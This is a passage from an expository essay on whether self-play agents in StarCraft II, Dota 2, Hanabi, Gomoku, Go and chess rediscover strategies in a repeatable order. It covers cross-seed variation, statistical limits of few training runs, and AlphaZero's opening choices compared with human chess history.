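Plain self-play was nearly as strong as the mixture in the fourth row, but on average it lost slightly more often than it won against its toughest earlier version. This is much milder than the cycling in rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that has used all three strategies always has a past version that beats it every time, so its lowest win rate is 0. The self-play agent probably forgot how to handle some old strategies while it improved against new ones. An average can hide short periods of worse forgetting, though, and the lowest of many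 measured win rates tends to be too low by chance.

Adding exploiters made the main agents stronger, but the lowest win rate is available only for leagues without them. These experiments therefore show that practice against past versions reduces forgetting, but not how much the exploiters contribute to that.

For the full 44-day league, Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next in at least 70 per cent of games. They found around 3,000,000 cycles that included at least one exploiter and around 200 among main agents alone. This is partly because more sets of three include an exploiter. With a copy every 2 billion steps, there were roughly 95 copies of each main agent, so main agents made up about a third of the players, and about 4 per cent of all possible sets of three contained only main agents. If cycles were equally common across all sets of three,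 main agents alone would still have formed more than 100,000.

The main agents improved almost steadily, even though StarCraft II has many strategy cycles. They were trained to keep beating all past players, while exploiters only had to find a strategy that worked at the time. Researchers who had saved only the main agents could easily have concluded that the game is almost transitive.

The league's Nash equilibrium also suggests that the agents rarely regressed, because at each point in training it gave most of its weight to recent players. Player 40, for example, entered the equilibrium when it was saved on day 20 and stayed there until newer agents completely dominated it five days later.

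### How the agents' strategies changed

Vinyals and colleagues charted the units that the Protoss agents built over the 44 days of training. The mix changed throughout, and the exploiters switched between armies much faster than the main agents did. The imitation networks could already build every unit, so these were changes in how often the agents chose each unit rather than onsets in the usual sense.

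Openings are even harder to interpret. A main agent had a 25 per cent chance of receiving an extra reward for following a build order from a human game, meaning the first 20 buildings and units the human player made. Training also penalised all agents for departing from the imitation network's choices. These incentives kept human openings in use throughout training, including some the agents might otherwise have dropped.

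An earlier, separate league shows a clearer sequence. DeepMind's January 2019 article *AlphaStar* describes 14 days of training in which the agents played only Protoss, on one map. Early in training, the agents favoured what the article calls "cheesy" strategies, such as quick rushes with Photon Cannons or Dark Templars. Photon Cannons are defensive towers that the attacker builds beside the opponent's base, and Dark Templars are invisible fighters.

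The agents later discarded these risky strategies. Some strengthened their economy by building more workers than a base would normally have. Others sacrificed two Oracles, which are flying units, to disrupt the opponent's workers. So the agents came to focus more on both sides' economies.

### The comparison with human players

DeepMind calls this process "similar to the way in which players have discovered new strategies" and defeated earlier favourites over the years since StarCraft came out. The comparison is about how new strategies displace old ones, not about whether human players also went from rushes to economic play. The evidence for that kind of recapitulation is poor.

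AlphaStar began by imitating people who had years of accumulated strategy, whereas the first people to play StarCraft had no earlier games to copy. If rushes were typical of early human play, the league's initial shift towards rushes took it back towards an earlier stage of human play.

Vinyals and colleagues also trained an agent without any human data in one of their smaller experiments, but this run gives no order of strategies to compare with the human one. The agent reached an Elo rating of only 149, compared with 418 for the easiest built-in computer opponent and 936 for the imitation network without any reinforcement learning. The experiment was much shorter than the full league, so a longer run might have got further.

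DeepMind's article also lacks human data for the comparison, as it doesn't record how often people used rushes or economic openings each year. Such a record would be hard to interpret anyway, because StarCraft's publisher changes the rules and maps from time to time. Players may drop a rush because an update weakened it, while the agents in the January league trained on a single version of the game.

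Rushes could also come first in both histories because they beat opponents who haven't yet learned to defend against them. A failed rush leaves the attacker behind, so rushing stops being worthwhile once enough opponents have learned the defence. We would expect this among almost any learners that compete with each other, even if the rest of their histories had nothing in common.

Vinyals and colleagues describe the second league's strategic changes mainly through unit counts. These don't show whether rushes came first again, so the second league can't serve as a rough check on the first.

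### OpenAI Five, which started from random play

OpenAI Five, described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), is a better test of what agents discover by themselves because it used no human games. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls a hero, a character that becomes stronger by collecting gold and other resources. Games last about 45 minutes.

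The five heroes on a team used copies of the same network. The network trained with PPO, playing 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and 20 per cent against past versions. Researchers still influenced what the agents learned by writing a reward that included gathering resources and the deaths of heroes, and by scripting item purchases by hand.

Early in training, the agents preferred large group fights to collecting resources. If they gained an early advantage, they often won in under 20 minutes. If their opponents avoided these fights, the agents fell behind, could not recover, and lost, often after more than 45 minutes.

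Later, the agents began to concentrate resources on their strongest heroes, as human teams do. They still relied on group fights when ahead, but when behind they avoided fights and gathered resources. The final agent played like people in many broad respects, but it moved heroes around the map more often and attacked more readily with badly wounded heroes.

This description comes from the comments of people who played against the agents, and Berner and colleagues warn that playing style is hard to analyse rigorously. It also leaves out how the agents got from random play to fighting as a team, since they could already do that by the stage described as "early in training".

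OpenAI Five and the January StarCraft league both moved from risky early aggression towards more attention to resources. But the researchers changed OpenAI Five's settings during training, and at least two of these changes could have produced its shift.

One was the discount factor. Berner and colleagues express it as a time horizon,

H = T / (1 − γ)

where *T* is the 0.133 seconds of game time between decisions. The weight of a reward that arrives after *t* seconds is then about e^(−t/H). Over the course of training, the horizon grew from 60 seconds to 840. With the first setting, a reward ten minutes away counts for less than a hundredth of one per cent of an immediate one, and with the last setting it counts for about 49 per cent. An agent with a one-minute horizon has little reason to save up for a fight that is ten minutes away.

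The other setting, "team spirit", rose from 0.3 to 1.0. It controls how much each hero is trained on the team's reward instead of its own. A hero trained mostly on its own reward gains little by leaving gold for a stronger teammate, so the higher setting may explain why the agents began to concentrate their resources.

Researchers also changed the network, the agents' inputs and actions, or the game's rules more than twenty times without restarting training, using a method they call surgery. In August 2018 they doubled the size of the network's main memory component, and in December they let the agents decide when to pay to revive a dead hero. They moved to a new version of Dota 2 three times. They also sometimes undid changes and returned to earlier versions of the agent, so they partly selected the training history that survives.

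### What Rerun can tell us

After OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch. It used the final version of the game and network from the beginning, and training took two months and about a fifth of the original computation. They stopped training once Rerun was winning more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

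Rerun shows that the method can reach this level of strength again. It is much weaker evidence about the order of learning, because the account of Rerun describes its strength, not its style of play. We don't know whether Rerun also went through a period of reckless group fights. If it didn't, the seed might not explain the difference, because Rerun also had a different history of rules and settings, including a horizon that started at 180 seconds instead of 60.

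The researchers made one comparison of what the two networks had learned, using their estimates of the chance of winning during a game. They ran Rerun's checkpoints on the first game of the original agent's match against the world champions. An early checkpoint's estimates already partly reflected which situations tend to lead to a win, and the estimates of later checkpoints converged on those of the original agent.

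This is weak evidence that the two agents understood the game in the same way. Both learned to predict the same thing, so their estimates would become similar as they became accurate, regardless of which strategies the agents used or the order in which they learned them. The comparison also covers only one game.

Berner and colleagues did carry out four smaller runs with identical settings, each using an eighth of Rerun's batch size and covering roughly the first week of training. Their TrueSkill ratings typically differed by about 2 points. On this scale, the stronger agent wins 80 per cent of the time with a gap of 8.3 points, and about 58 per cent with a gap of 2. Strength therefore rose similarly in all four runs, but agents with equal ratings can still have learned different things.

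### How many runs would be enough?

If agents go through a certain sequence in only 5 per cent of runs, a researcher who trains one agent still has a 5 per cent chance of seeing it, so a single run can't rule out that the sequence is quite rare. The chance that three runs would all show it is also about 5 per cent if its true frequency is 37 per cent, and the same is true of ten runs if its frequency is 74 per cent. To support a claim that at least 95 per cent of runs go through the sequence, we would need about 59 runs without an exception.

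These figures are based on the assumption that the researchers specified the order of strategies before examining the run. For StarCraft II and Dota 2, they described the order afterwards, so the description is bound to fit that run and can only be tested on later ones.

Ten more runs like Rerun would have taken about 1,500 petaflop/s-days, roughly twice what OpenAI Five had used when it beat the world champions. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The four small runs used far less computation, and their checkpoints could have shown whether group fights came before resource gathering in every run, if the agents learned to do either.

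## Repeated runs of the same game: what recurs and what differs

Training the same system several times can show which parts of its behaviour depend on chance, but a handful of runs leaves a lot of room for doubt. When all *n* runs show a strategy, the exact one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on its frequency *p* follows from

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For three runs the bound is only 37 per cent, and a single exception lowers it considerably.

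| Number of runs | Lower bound if all show the strategy | Lower bound if all but one show it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 8 | 69% | 53% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |

By the same arithmetic, a strategy that appeared in none of the three hide-and-seek runs could still occur in up to 63 per cent of all runs. This bound applies only to runs with the same set-up, because a different network or training setting could give a different frequency.

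Few studies compare the order of learning across many seeds, but several compare the finished agents. Cooperative games are especially useful for this because researchers can pair agents from different runs and see whether they still play well together, a test called cross-play.

### Strong players that fail together

In the card game Hanabi, players see their partners' cards but not their own. The team tries to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card played correctly, up to 25. Each hint uses up one of a limited supply of tokens and points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. Three misplayed cards end the game.

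A hint can mean more than its literal content. If two players both treat "this card is green" as "you can play this card now", they don't need a second hint about the card's rank. This convention works only if both players follow it.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using three seeds for each of four network designs. The table shows the agents' average scores in two-player games.

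| Training method | With itself | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents are all excellent players, but most pairs fail almost completely when they play together. In one pair, the first agent named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while the second took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

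The score of 2.52 overstates the effect of the seed alone, because most pairs also differed in network design. Hu and colleagues mention an earlier self-play agent that scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed. But they had picked that agent for its high cross-play score, so it is probably better than average at playing with others.

A simpler game shows why self-play has this problem. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, which are interchangeable, so two separately trained agents choose the same lever only one time in nine and earn 0.11 points on average.

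Other-Play changes the objective to

maximise the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all φ

Here *J* is the expected return, π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Each player therefore trains with a partner whose labels are shuffled at random. The agents can no longer coordinate by agreeing on "the third lever", so they choose the 0.9 lever, and so do agents from separate runs.

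In Hanabi, Other-Play's relabelling φ shuffles the five colours. This prevents agents from giving different colours different meanings, but they can still adopt conventions that treat all colours alike. One Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

With Other-Play alone, agents with the simplest network design cooperated almost perfectly with agents from other runs, while more complex designs produced more varied strategies and lower cross-play scores. This tentatively suggests that larger networks make runs less alike, but each design had only three seeds.

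### Training settings that make runs agree

A single training setting can affect how much separate runs differ. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained Hanabi agents with PPO and varied the entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly training encourages an agent to keep its choices random. After training, they made each agent always take its most probable action. They used four seeds per setting, or five in the five-player game.

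| Players | Low coefficient: same run | Low coefficient: different runs | High coefficient: same run | High coefficient: different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low coefficient was 0.01 and the high one was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. With two players, the higher coefficient changed the self-play score by only 0.03 points, so that score alone would not have revealed the much larger change in how well the runs agreed.

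The effect may arise because an arbitrary code is less useful when the partner often acts at random. Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of training, a high enough coefficient leads to the same policy from every starting point. But that policy can be poor. In Yokai, another cooperative game, runs agreed fully only when the coefficient was so high that the agents could hardly learn to play.

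Networks with no memory of earlier turns needed a much higher coefficient than networks with memory. Forkel and colleagues suggest that agents without memory have to pack more meaning into each hint, so they need more specialised conventions.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether implementation details make runs differ more than seeds do. They trained Other-Play agents on Yokai with 22 implementations and eight seeds each. The implementations differed in network type, number of hidden layers, learning-rate schedule and other details. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from another, a difference well within the margin of error.

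This agreement applies only to implementations that learned to play. Wolski and colleagues discarded 11 of the 22 because their average self-play score was below 5, and the remaining 11 all used networks with memory. Even among these, three of one implementation's eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the rest.

A few weak seeds can also distort the average. Eight seeds form 28 pairs, and 18 of these include at least one of the three weak seeds. The 28 scores are not independent, so Wolski and colleagues used each seed in only one pairing per implementation when they estimated the margins of error. They also found that cross-play scores fell into clusters, perhaps because runs settle on one of a few sets of conventions. An experiment with only two or three seeds could easily miss one of these sets.

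### Common conventions and rare ones

Cross-play scores show that runs have different conventions, but not which ones. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured conventions directly in Hanabi games played by people and by trained agents. Whenever a player played a card, they calculated the exact probability that the play would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then calculated

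convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

If ten plays each have a 30 per cent chance of failing and only one fails, the gap between the expected and actual failure rates is 20 percentage points. The players must have had more information or been lucky. Over thousands of plays, luck averages out, so a large gap suggests that the partners' hints conveyed more than their literal content.

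The agents came from an earlier project, *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), which trained agents in levels. A level 1 agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they had been random, so it infers from a hint only what the rules guarantee. A level 2 agent interprets them as if a level 1 agent had made them, and so on. The project released five agents per level, each trained with a different seed.

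The convention gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, compared with 26.2 for people. At level 5, three-quarters of the gap came from playing a card immediately after the partner had named its colour. By the literal reading, 41.1 per cent of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8 per cent did.

To compare seeds, Fukushima and Puphal sorted the plays into categories by context, such as what the partner had just done and which hints the card had received, and looked at the ten categories with the largest gaps at each of levels 2 to 5. In the common categories, the gap varied little between seeds. After they allowed for chance differences between games, its standard deviation across seeds was at most 2.9 points, or 3 to 9 per cent of the gap.

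Runs with different seeds agreed on the common conventions and differed greatly only in rare categories, each with less than 1 per cent of plays. For example, in one level 4 category of cards that no hint had touched, the gap ranged from 18.1 points with one seed to 47.8 with another.

*Off-Belief Learning* suggests a possible reason. In a small test game, its agents also began to differ between runs at higher levels. Hu and colleagues attribute this to situations that seldom occur in training. Agents get little practice in them, and each level builds on the errors of the one before.

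The agreement on common conventions may not occur in ordinary self-play, because off-belief learning is designed to produce the same policy from any seed. In theory, it has only one solution at each level. Level 4 agents scored 24.10 with themselves and 23.76 with agents from other runs, so they were far more alike than the self-play agents that scored 2.52 together.

Fukushima and Puphal also compare only finished agents. With every seed, the gap increased from level 2 to level 5, but the levels are separate, successive rounds of training, not checkpoints of a single run. The results don't show which conventions an agent learned first within a level.

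Agents can also be alike in what they fail to learn. In the community whose games the study used, people teach each other a convention called the finesse, in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different one. When a colour hint pointed to a different card from the one played, the gap was 61.3 points for people and only 13.7 for level 5 agents. The agents also rarely made such plays. A convention that is useful to people can therefore be nearly absent from every run of a training method.

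### Forced threats in Gomoku and Go

In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained small AlphaZero-style agents on full-sized Go and on 9 × 9 Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row. They tracked the agents' skill during training at responding to threats that require an immediate defence, such as an opponent being about to complete a row of five.

They compared three versions of training, each with three seeds and 40 iterations of self-play and network updates. The first was ordinary self-play. In the second, handwritten tactical rules increased the search's initial preference for attacking and defensive moves. In the third, the rules restricted the search to these moves whenever the position contained an urgent threat or opportunity. The network never received the rules' output directly, so it could learn from them only through the search results and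 the games that followed.

The table shows how often the trained agents found a correct defence with the rules switched off. The tests still used a short search.

| Training | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Rules raise the preference for tactical moves | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Rules restrict the search to tactical moves | 26.3% | 33.8% |

The guided search taught the networks part of the skill. But with the restrictive rules switched back on, all the tested agents responded correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, so most of the ability still came from the rules. Restricting the search and merely influencing it taught the skill about equally well.

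Li and colleagues tracked this skill across checkpoints for one Gomoku seed, using 271 positions. Before training, the three versions of the agent each got between 4 and 7 positions right. After 40 iterations, the agent trained with restrictive rules got 47 right and the one trained with milder rules got 22. The ordinary self-play agent got none right, although it had reached 5.5 per cent after two iterations. If onset were defined as reaching 5 per cent, this agent's onset would be at iteration 2, even though it had lost the skill by the end of training.

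The guided agents' knowledge was also narrow. Of 1,500 positions with unfamiliar arrangements of stones, the agent trained with restrictive rules got 67 right, and the agent trained by ordinary self-play got 48.

Li and colleagues pool the final results of all three seeds, so we can't tell how closely the seeds agreed. The average gain of 12.5 points in Gomoku could mean that each seed gained about that much, or that one gained 37.5 points and the others nothing. They acknowledge that three seeds are too few to estimate the variation reliably.

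Training was also very short, with 3,200 self-play games per Gomoku run and 1,280 per Go run, so the fact that ordinary self-play didn't learn the defence is little evidence about strong agents. A weak opponent may seldom create serious threats, which would give the agent little practice at answering them.

### Skills that strong players need, and choices between near-equals

The results so far suggest a distinction between skills that any strong player needs and choices between about equally good options. A Gomoku player that doesn't block an obvious threat will lose to any competent opponent, so agents should eventually learn to block in every run that produces a strong player. In Hanabi, level 1 agents score about 21 points without conventions, while agents that use them score about 24. Reaching 24 may require some convention about which cards are playable, but several conventions can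 work.

In chess, too, many concepts developed similarly in AlphaZero's first and second training runs, but of its four runs, two favored one reply to the Ruy Lopez and two favored another.

Fukushima and Puphal prevented a trained level 5 agent from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, and its average score fell by 2.03 points, from 24.10 to 22.07. The agent made many of the blocked plays a turn later. When they prevented it from ever playing cards that had received only colour hints, its score fell by 5.77 points. The agent needed the information in the hints more than it needed to act on them at once. They didn't retrain the agent, so it couldn't learn a new convention that might have recovered more of the loss.

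Blocking the eight categories of conventions that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.77 points in total when they were blocked one at a time, but by 1.84 points when they were all blocked at once. This makes sense if one convention can partly replace another.

Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a skill is necessary, because the training method may favour one option. In Hanabi, Other-Play consistently leads to conventions based on rank hints. *Off-Belief Learning* produced an agent that used colour hints instead by adding an extra reward for those hints early in training. Other-Play agents scored 22.81 with a rank-based partner and 4.05 with this colour-based one. Level 4 off-belief agents did better with the colour-based partner, scoring 21.78 with it and 14.46 with the rank-based one.

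A different method or a temporary reward produces colour conventions, so someone who trained only five Other-Play agents might wrongly conclude that good Hanabi players need rank conventions. A better test would be to reward some agents for using the alternative convention early in training, then remove that reward and see whether they become as strong as the others.

Some seeds learn worse strategies than others, so a difference between seeds doesn't prove that the options are equally good. Three of the Yokai seeds were weaker players, and the hide-and-seek runs on the larger map that never learned to use ramps lacked a skill that would have helped their seekers. Before treating a difference as a matter of convention, researchers need to check that the agents are about equally strong, including against opponents or partners from other runs.

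Runs look more alike when researchers describe strategies broadly. In every successful Hanabi run, agents could learn to use hints to show which cards are playable, but they might learn to use colour hints for this in only some runs. Two studies of the same agents could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the order of learning repeats, if one describes strategies more narrowly than the other.

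## Chess openings: AlphaZero's training against five centuries of games

Chess players have recorded their games for more than five centuries. McGrath and colleagues compared the history of human openings with AlphaZero's play at successive training checkpoints and concluded that AlphaZero did not repeat that history. Human players used a wider range of first moves over time, while AlphaZero used a narrower one.

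The comparison uses chess notation, in which each square has a letter from a to h for its column and a number from 1 to 8 for its row. Players write a move as the piece's initial followed by the square it goes to. A knight is N because K stands for the king, and a pawn has no letter. In 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3, White moves a pawn to e4, Black moves a pawn to e5, and White then moves a knight to f3. Three dots mark a move by Black, as in 1...e5.

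### From random moves to openings

White has 20 possible first moves, and an untrained network gives each a probability of about 5 per cent. AlphaZero's policy prior stayed close to this for the first 25,000 of its million training steps. Then the probabilities of 1. e4 and 1. d4 rose quickly, and the network fully adopted 1. e4 within about 10,000 steps.

AlphaZero's replies to 1. e4 changed in the same period. At first, it gave all 20 of Black's legal moves equal probability, so four popular human replies (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) had a combined probability of 20 per cent. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, this grew to 80 per cent.

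The network learned some moves and later dropped them. After 1. e4 e5, it quickly learned both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3, then dropped 2. d4 almost as quickly. Black can answer 2. d4 by exchanging pawns and, if White recaptures with the queen, gain time by attacking it with a knight. This problem appears only several plies later, which may be why the move looked good at first.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that openings appear at this point because the network has just learned roughly what the pieces are worth. A slightly better first move makes little difference between players who may give away a queen later. The evidence is mainly that openings appear soon after the network learns piece values. A stricter test would be to start training with a network that already encodes those values and check whether openings appear sooner.

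The random games that fill the training buffer at the start are another possible but unlikely cause of the delay. A network can't learn openings from random games, but training gets through a full buffer's worth of positions in fewer than 250 steps, and by step 25,000 the system had updated the network that plays the games 25 times.

### Measuring variety

Entropy measures how varied a set of choices is. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of move *i*, the entropy in bits is

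H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A player who always opens with 1. e4 has an entropy of 0, and one who chooses evenly between 1. e4 and 1. d4 has an entropy of 1 bit. Raising 2 to the power *H* gives the number of equally likely moves that would produce the same entropy.

| First moves | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, run 1 | 2.76 | 6.8 |
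| AlphaZero after a million steps, run 2 | 2.81 | 7.0 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, run 3 | 3.02 | 8.1 |
| Human games, 1400 to 1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

The three runs ended with similar amounts of variety. In the oldest human games, nearly everyone opened with 1. e4. The entropy of first moves was 0.33 bits, the same as for a split of about 94 to 6 between two moves. By the early twentieth century, 1. d4 had become slightly more popular than 1. e4, and 1. c4 and 1. Nf3 gained ground later.

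AlphaZero began playing 1. e4 and 1. d4 at about the same time instead of starting with one and branching out. Late in training, it moved towards 1. d4, as people had done. McGrath and colleagues warn against reading much into this preference, because it comes from quick training games with added randomness.

### Why the trends run in opposite directions

Different starting points explain much of the contrast between AlphaZero and human players. AlphaZero began by choosing uniformly among the 20 possible first moves, which gives the highest possible entropy, so its entropy could only fall. The entropy of human first moves was close to zero at the start and could hardly fall further. Any program that starts with random play and learns to avoid bad moves will narrow its choices at first, whatever it later discovers about openings.

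McGrath and colleagues say the reason for the difference is unclear. They suggest it could reflect a fundamental difference between people and neural networks, but they also note that the human games come from relatively expert players, while AlphaZero's history includes its time as a beginner. It might be fairer to start the comparison at around 60,000 steps, when AlphaZero already knew the basic openings, and check whether its choices widened or narrowed from there.

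AlphaZero's final entropy is also hard to compare with the human figure, because training adds noise to the search and picks early moves partly at random. An agent that favors only 1. e4 but makes a uniformly random move a quarter of the time would have an entropy of 1.80 bits, almost the same as top-level human play. The effect on AlphaZero is probably smaller, since its search spends few simulations on moves that turn out badly. The randomness can't explain why the entropy fell, because it was present throughout training.

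The human figures count moves that people played, whereas AlphaZero's come from its prior, before any search. An informal test on a chess forum, *Policy determining quiet early opening preferences of Leela*, compared moves before and after search in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained in the style of AlphaZero. In early opening positions, the network's top move without search matched its choice after half a second of search about 80 per cent of the time, and its choice after five seconds 77 per cent of the time. The prior is therefore a reasonable guide to Leela's top move after search, but the test doesn't check the probabilities of the other moves, which also affect entropy.

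The human entropy describes a whole population, while each of AlphaZero's figures describes a single network. If half of all players always open with 1. e4 and the other half always open with 1. d4, the population has an entropy of 1 bit, but each player has an entropy of 0. Human entropy could therefore increase without any player varying their openings more.

### The surviving human games

McGrath and colleagues took their human games from a ChessBase database. It has only 135 games from before 1800, the earliest played in Valencia in 1475. They used another 1,175 games from 1800 to 1850, 9,615 from 1850 to 1900, and about 10,000 for each decade after that.

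The way the early games survived is a bigger problem than their small number. A random sample of 135 games would give the entropy to within about 0.2 bits, an error far too small to close the gap with 1.87. But people presumably kept games that they found instructive or brilliant, and a few players or writers could dominate so small a collection. The kind of player in the sample also changes over time. For the years after 1970, McGrath and colleagues chose games by the highest-rated players.

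Early players' choices also reflected taste, whereas AlphaZero's reward does not depend on style. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman, 2023) describes the Romantic style of the eighteenth century, when players valued winning with flair, could regard declining a gambit (an offer of material) as ungentlemanly, and rarely opened with the queen's pawn. By the 1927 world championship match, taste had changed so much that almost every game was a Queen's Gambit Declined, which begins with 1. d4. The low entropy before 1800 may therefore reflect manners as much as players' understanding.

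People also learn openings from others instead of discovering them. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* found that club players rated around 1,700 followed known opening theory for an average of about 14 plies, and masters for 18. A modern beginner can learn from a book what took earlier players generations to work out, so the history of chess doesn't show the order in which any one person discovered openings.

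### How opening moves spread among people

To study this inheritance, Lappo and colleagues analysed 3.45 million games from 1971 to 2019 between players rated at least 2,000. Their starting point is a model in which players pick their moves at random from the previous year's games. On average, each move then keeps its share. They compare this with a model in which some moves spread faster than others:

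expected share of move i next year = fᵢ pᵢ / Σ fⱼ pⱼ

Here *p* is a move's current share and *f* is its cultural fitness. Suppose two moves have shares of 30 and 70 per cent and fitnesses of 1.2 and 1. The rarer move's expected share next year is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.70), or 34 per cent.

The full model lets fitness depend on how common a move already is, on how often it wins, and on what the top 50 players do. Lappo and colleagues fitted it to three positions and found a different influence in each:

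- After 1. d4, the replies 1...d5 and 1...Nf6 both did better when they were less common. The effect is small, at most 1.9 percentage points for 1...d5.
- In the Caro-Kann (1. e4 c6 2. d4 d5), White captured on d5 less and less often, apparently because players who did so had poor results.
- In the Najdorf Sicilian, 6. h3 became popular, and its spread followed the results of the top 50 players.

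These are correlations, and Lappo and colleagues concentrated on effects that chess history could explain. Ordinary players could have taken up 6. h3 by copying star players or by consulting chess programs, which also recommend such pawn moves.

It makes sense for people to prefer rarer moves, because a human opponent may not have prepared for them. In self-play, the same network plays both sides, so neither can be better prepared. This could be one reason for people to keep a wider choice of openings than a self-play agent needs, though AlphaZero's noisy prior was more varied than human first moves.

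Chess programs are unlikely to have caused the growth in human first-move entropy. Lappo and colleagues found that how often players chose each first move hardly changed between 1971 and 2019, so most of the growth probably happened earlier, before programs could beat the best players. Programs should have more influence a few moves later, where players have several good options and can prepare new ideas.

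### The Ruy Lopez in four runs

The Ruy Lopez begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. The bishop attacks the knight that defends Black's pawn on e5. Black can challenge the bishop with 3...a6 or attack White's pawn on e4 with 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence. McGrath and colleagues give the final prior for these two replies in four AlphaZero runs with different seeds.

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
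|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% | 48.7% |
| 3...a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% | 45.4% |
| 3...Bc5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Each network strongly favours one move, but the average over the four is almost evenly split. If we count all the remaining moves as one, the entropy is about 0.6 bits for a single run and 1.3 bits for the average distribution. The four runs together therefore resemble a population of players with different habits, which is also what the human figures describe.

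The training loop may lead each network to favor one of the two replies instead of dividing its probability between them, even though many players now consider them equally good. A slightly higher prior leads the search to run more simulations on a move, and the network then learns to imitate the search. If neither move is clearly better, nothing corrects a small early lead, and which move gets that lead is a matter of chance. Separate runs can therefore settle on different replies, as they can with conventions in Hanabi.

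McGrath and colleagues argue that the split supports the human view that neither reply has a clear advantage. A more direct test would be a match from this position between a network that prefers one defence and a network that prefers the other, with each playing both sides. Four runs are also too few to estimate precisely how often networks come to prefer each reply. With two out of four, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the Berlin's share of runs is 7 to 93 per cent.

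People long considered the Berlin somewhat passive and slightly worse than 3...a6. According to the Chess.com article *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, it became popular at the top level only after Kramnik used it successfully against Garry Kasparov in their 2000 world championship match. In the AlphaZero run that McGrath and colleagues plot, the network rapidly adopted the Berlin after about 100,000 steps, a tenth of the way through training. They present this as a notable difference from human history.

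That is true of the run McGrath and colleagues plot, but two of the four runs settled on 3...a6, the traditional human choice. A researcher who had trained only run 1 might have reported that AlphaZero agreed with centuries of human theory. Openings may also be more stable across runs than this example suggests. McGrath and colleagues report many preferences that differed between runs, but they don't say how many stayed the same, and they chose to describe a defence closely associated with Kramnik, a co-author.

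Human chess history is also a single run. Lappo and colleagues use Kramnik's match as an example of how a leading player can start a trend. If he had prepared something else, the Berlin might have stayed out of fashion for longer. We can't replay chess history to see whether people would usually neglect the Berlin, so a difference in timing between one AlphaZero run and the human record could be due to chance on either side.

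### Earlier AlphaZero games and Leela Chess Zero

In their 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues listed the 12 most popular human openings, each with more than 100,000 games in an online database, and plotted how often AlphaZero played them in its training games. They report that AlphaZero discovered every one independently and played it frequently. The plots show games in which search and random choices affected the moves, whereas the later study measured the prior.

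Saying that AlphaZero "discovered" an opening means more for some of these openings than for others. The English Opening is the single move 1. c4, which a random player makes in one game out of 20. The list's version of the Ruy Lopez is six plies long. If there are about 25 legal moves per ply, random play would produce it only once in about 240 million games, so its frequent use is clear evidence of learning. The list includes only human favourites, so it shows which of those AlphaZero also played but omits any openings it played that people neglect.

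The chess coach Alberto Chueca writes that AlphaZero favoured the French defence (1. e4 e6) early in its training and almost stopped playing it after about two hours. If he is right, AlphaZero dropped the French as it did 2. d4. Silver and colleagues' match results fit this account. In games against Stockfish that started from the French, AlphaZero won 39 of 50 as White, more than from any other opening they list. This suggests that the French is difficult for Black, though Stockfish may simply have played it badly.

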